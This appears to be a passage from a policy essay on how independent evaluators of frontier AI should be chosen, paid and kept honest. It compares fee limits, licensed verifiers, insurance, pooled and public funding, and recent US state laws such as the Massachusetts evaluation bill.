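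The AI evaluation industry is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most of them could do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people, and they specialise. A lottery that assigned biological weapons experts to test a model for deception would produce an independent but poor evaluation.

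### Limits on shares and fees

Proposals for AI differ mainly in who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and what is supposed to keep the evaluator honest.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main reason to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on shares and fees | The developer | The developer | No single client matters too much |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | A dishonest verifier could lose its licence |
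| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, from premiums | The insurer pays if it underestimates the risk |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | No developer can dismiss the evaluator |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The evaluator earns no fees from developers |

The first approach, which changes the least, is to limit auditors' shareholdings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor not directly own shares in the company under audit, and that the rest of the team disclose any they hold. A complete ban would exclude many experts, because people who have worked at AI companies often hold shares and cannot quickly sell them if the company is private.

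Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for a large part of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they do not choose a number for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If an evaluator had five of those developers as clients, they could supply at most 75% of its revenue under a 15% limit, or 50% under a 10% limit. The evaluator would have to earn the rest elsewhere, for example by testing less advanced AI systems.

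Limiting the share of income an evaluator can earn from any one client makes it easier for the evaluator to criticise one developer, but does less to make it credible when it objects that a rule is unworkable. If an evaluator has five developers as clients and the rule burdens all of them, all five benefit when the regulator drops it. A regulator would need to know what share of the evaluator's income comes from everyone the rule covers, as well as the share from its largest client.

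AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues support this ban but consider it insufficient, since an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They propose moving away from payment by the audited company before the industry grows much larger.

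### Licensed verifiers

Some legal scholars and policy analysts want governments to license private organisations to check AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, and licensed organisations compete to oversee developers and hold them to those outcomes. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster.

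AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces how the idea has spread. The non-profit Fathom turned a version of it into model legislation. Fathom also backed California's SB 813, a failed bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a licensed organisation's standards. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. In July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations that report to federal overseers.

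This approach could prevent some disputes about whether a rule is feasible. If the government sets only the required outcome, a verifier that finds a test useless can replace it without asking anyone to change the law. But a verifier could replace a difficult test with an easy one to please a client, and would not have to defend the change in public. The government would therefore need to require verifiers to publish and explain such changes.

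Competition among verifiers could also produce useful evidence. If one verifier says that nobody can check a requirement and another checks it every month, the regulator can compare their work. The second verifier may have a better method or may be lenient.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers under these proposals. The results in Gujarat support this objection, since many auditors there continued to file false reports even though they too risked losing their certificates. A licence is likely to work better if the regulator regularly repeats some of the verifiers' tests and acts on what it finds.

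### Compulsory insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to assess the risk accurately. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for that benefit. A company that insures most of the neighbourhood gains much more from each improvement.

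An insurer that said nobody can measure a risk would have some credibility, because it gives up a premium when it refuses to sell a policy. But it might also refuse because the risk is measurable and very large. If the law required insurance, a refusal by every insurer would keep the model off the market. Insurers would then be deciding what should happen when nobody can show that a model is safe, which is normally the government's decision.

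Insurers also have less reason to care about losses above the maximum they must pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $1 million. The damage from a real catastrophe could easily exceed what any insurer can pay.

Experience with insurance so far is discouraging. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not learn to verify customers' security well enough to improve it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley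 have asked governments for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Those requests concern everyday mistakes, which should be easier to price than rare catastrophes. An insurer could demand access to a developer's models before selling it a policy, but would still need evaluators able to interpret the findings.

### Pooled and public funding

A pooled fund comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels it cites, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected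 way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

The proposal lacks two important parts of the Gujarat experiment, repeat tests by a second team and rewards for accuracy, although a fund could add both. The fund would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. If companies could stop contributing whenever they liked, the fund would have reason to avoid upsetting them as a group. A compulsory levy would reduce this problem.

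Governments can also fund evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. It does not depend on fees, but a government that wants to attract AI companies, or to appear tough on them, may pressure its evaluators. A public evaluator would be more credible if ministers could not block its reports.

Brundage and colleagues discuss pooled funds, levies and payment by insurers, but recommend none because there is little evidence about how well these work. They want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture for evaluation suggests that developers' money will remain important for some time.

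Several people in this debate have a stake in the answer. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Its funders include Fathom, which backs licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). People from both organisations also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper leaves the choice of payment model open, which makes it less likely that either funder dictated the conclusion.

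### What American states require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and public authorities have some power to check their claims. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement, along with other provisions, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and instead required an annual report to the legislature recommending changes.

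California still has to settle much of the detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists open questions such as how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI. Evaluators could try to influence the annual recommendations to the legislature, but these concern which companies the law should cover, not whether anyone can carry out a particular check.

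New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires an annual third-party audit, mainly to check that developers follow their own safety guidelines and make the required disclosures.

The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to go further, with a bill that would require an independent evaluation of leading developers' models at least every 120 days (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Evaluators would assess the risk of a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use their findings to halt AI development. Anthropic supports the proposal. OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach and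 warns that such frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

Evaluators could help settle part of this dispute by publishing how many people each evaluation needs and for how long, which they are best placed to know. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluation needs 20 people for two months. Five developers with three evaluations a year each would then need the equivalent of 50 full-time evaluators. A field with a few hundred specialists could manage that, but not if each evaluation took 100 people.

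The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of an amendment offered the day before the vote, contains several arrangements that scholars have proposed. Evaluators would tell the attorney general who funds them and what other recent work they have done for the developer. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, and arrange government or pooled funding if legislators provided the money. A developer could pay its evaluator at market rates until another source of funding existed. The evaluator could have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, but it is unclear how large a fee would count as dependence.

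Under the amendment, evaluations could become compulsory as early as 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have up to a year after the law took effect to develop the plan for evaluators' standards and funding. Evaluators might therefore have to start work before anyone had defined who was qualified to do it.

The Massachusetts bill may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that negotiators from the two chambers have been working on it since 30 July, and that the House version has no AI provisions. The negotiators still had not agreed on a text in early December, and the bill will lapse if the two chambers do not pass one by 5 January 2027.

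### A formal channel for objections

None of these state measures is known to give evaluators a formal way to advise that a requirement is unworkable. Under the Massachusetts amendment, an evaluator would describe its methods and could presumably write that it had been unable to assess a certain risk, but no official would have to respond. The attorney general could rate evaluators partly on how often they had found serious risks and on feedback from developers. An evaluator would have no clear way to improve its rating by correctly reporting that a required test did not work.

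A legislature could instead require every evaluator to state each year whether it could carry out each required check and, if not, why. The regulator would then have to publish a reasoned answer. In 1970, the Clean Air Act gave the National Academy of Sciences a similar role, but it covered only one question, and carmakers were not the Academy's clients.

A duty to report could especially help honest evaluators, who may otherwise stay silent to avoid looking like industry proxies. If the law requires everyone to answer the same questions, speaking up reveals less about whose side an evaluator is on. This is an inference, since nobody has tried such a duty for AI evaluators.

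### Safeguards for the objection itself

Even a well-funded evaluator can be wrong, so a regulator also needs ways to check the objection.

Publishing the data is the best-tested safeguard. Some of EPA's advisers on ballast water later used published data to correct their own panel's report. An AI evaluator may be unable to publish evidence that contains a company's secrets, but a regulator could examine it in private. The Massachusetts amendment does not ensure this, because the developer would send the attorney general only a redacted copy of its annual audit report.

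Professions such as financial auditing already require some disclosure of clients and other conflicts. Disclosure helps the regulator decide how much weight to give an objection, though it does not make the objection more accurate. An evaluator that objects to a rule as unworkable should also disclose which clients would benefit and whether any of them had asked it to object. This recommendation is an inference from the 2023 campaign against the American audit proposal, in which audit firms urged their clients to send letters.

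Many assessors have proposed alternative requirements, with mixed results. Auditors of hiring software wanted a minimum sample size, which would have made their calculations more reliable. EY's narrower wording for the 2023 audit proposal would have excluded many laws from auditors' review. An evaluator should therefore state what its alternative would miss. For example, if it wants to test a model monthly instead of after every update, it could estimate how long a dangerous update might be in use before anyone checked it. No regulator in these disputes appears to have required such an estimate.

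Evaluators should also be as ready to report that a rule is too weak as that it is unworkable. New York's bias auditors and BSI reported weak rules without being asked, although the stricter rules they wanted would also have brought them work. A regulator could ask for both kinds of problem in the same report and track how the warnings turned out. An evaluator might add a few trivial complaints about weak rules to look balanced, so the regulator should judge the content of the warnings and not just count them. Nobody has tested whether these measures make evaluators' advice more accurate.

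Finally, a body with no clients in the industry can review the objection. Governments have tried several versions of this. For example, scientists reviewed California's findings on ballast water. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the measurements had audit clients, but never audited the type of factory they were checking. So a reviewer may only need to have no stake in the particular dispute, which would make suitable reviewers easier to find.

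The reviewer could borrow Gujarat's method and repeat a random sample of the tests behind an objection. If 10 of an evaluator's 50 test results are false, a reviewer who repeats 10 of the 50 at random has about a 92% chance of including at least one false result. This would not reveal tests that the evaluator had chosen not to run, so the reviewer should also be free to design its own. For frontier models, the reviewer would need a legal right to the same access as the evaluator. Otherwise, a developer that benefited from the objection could refuse to let anyone check it.
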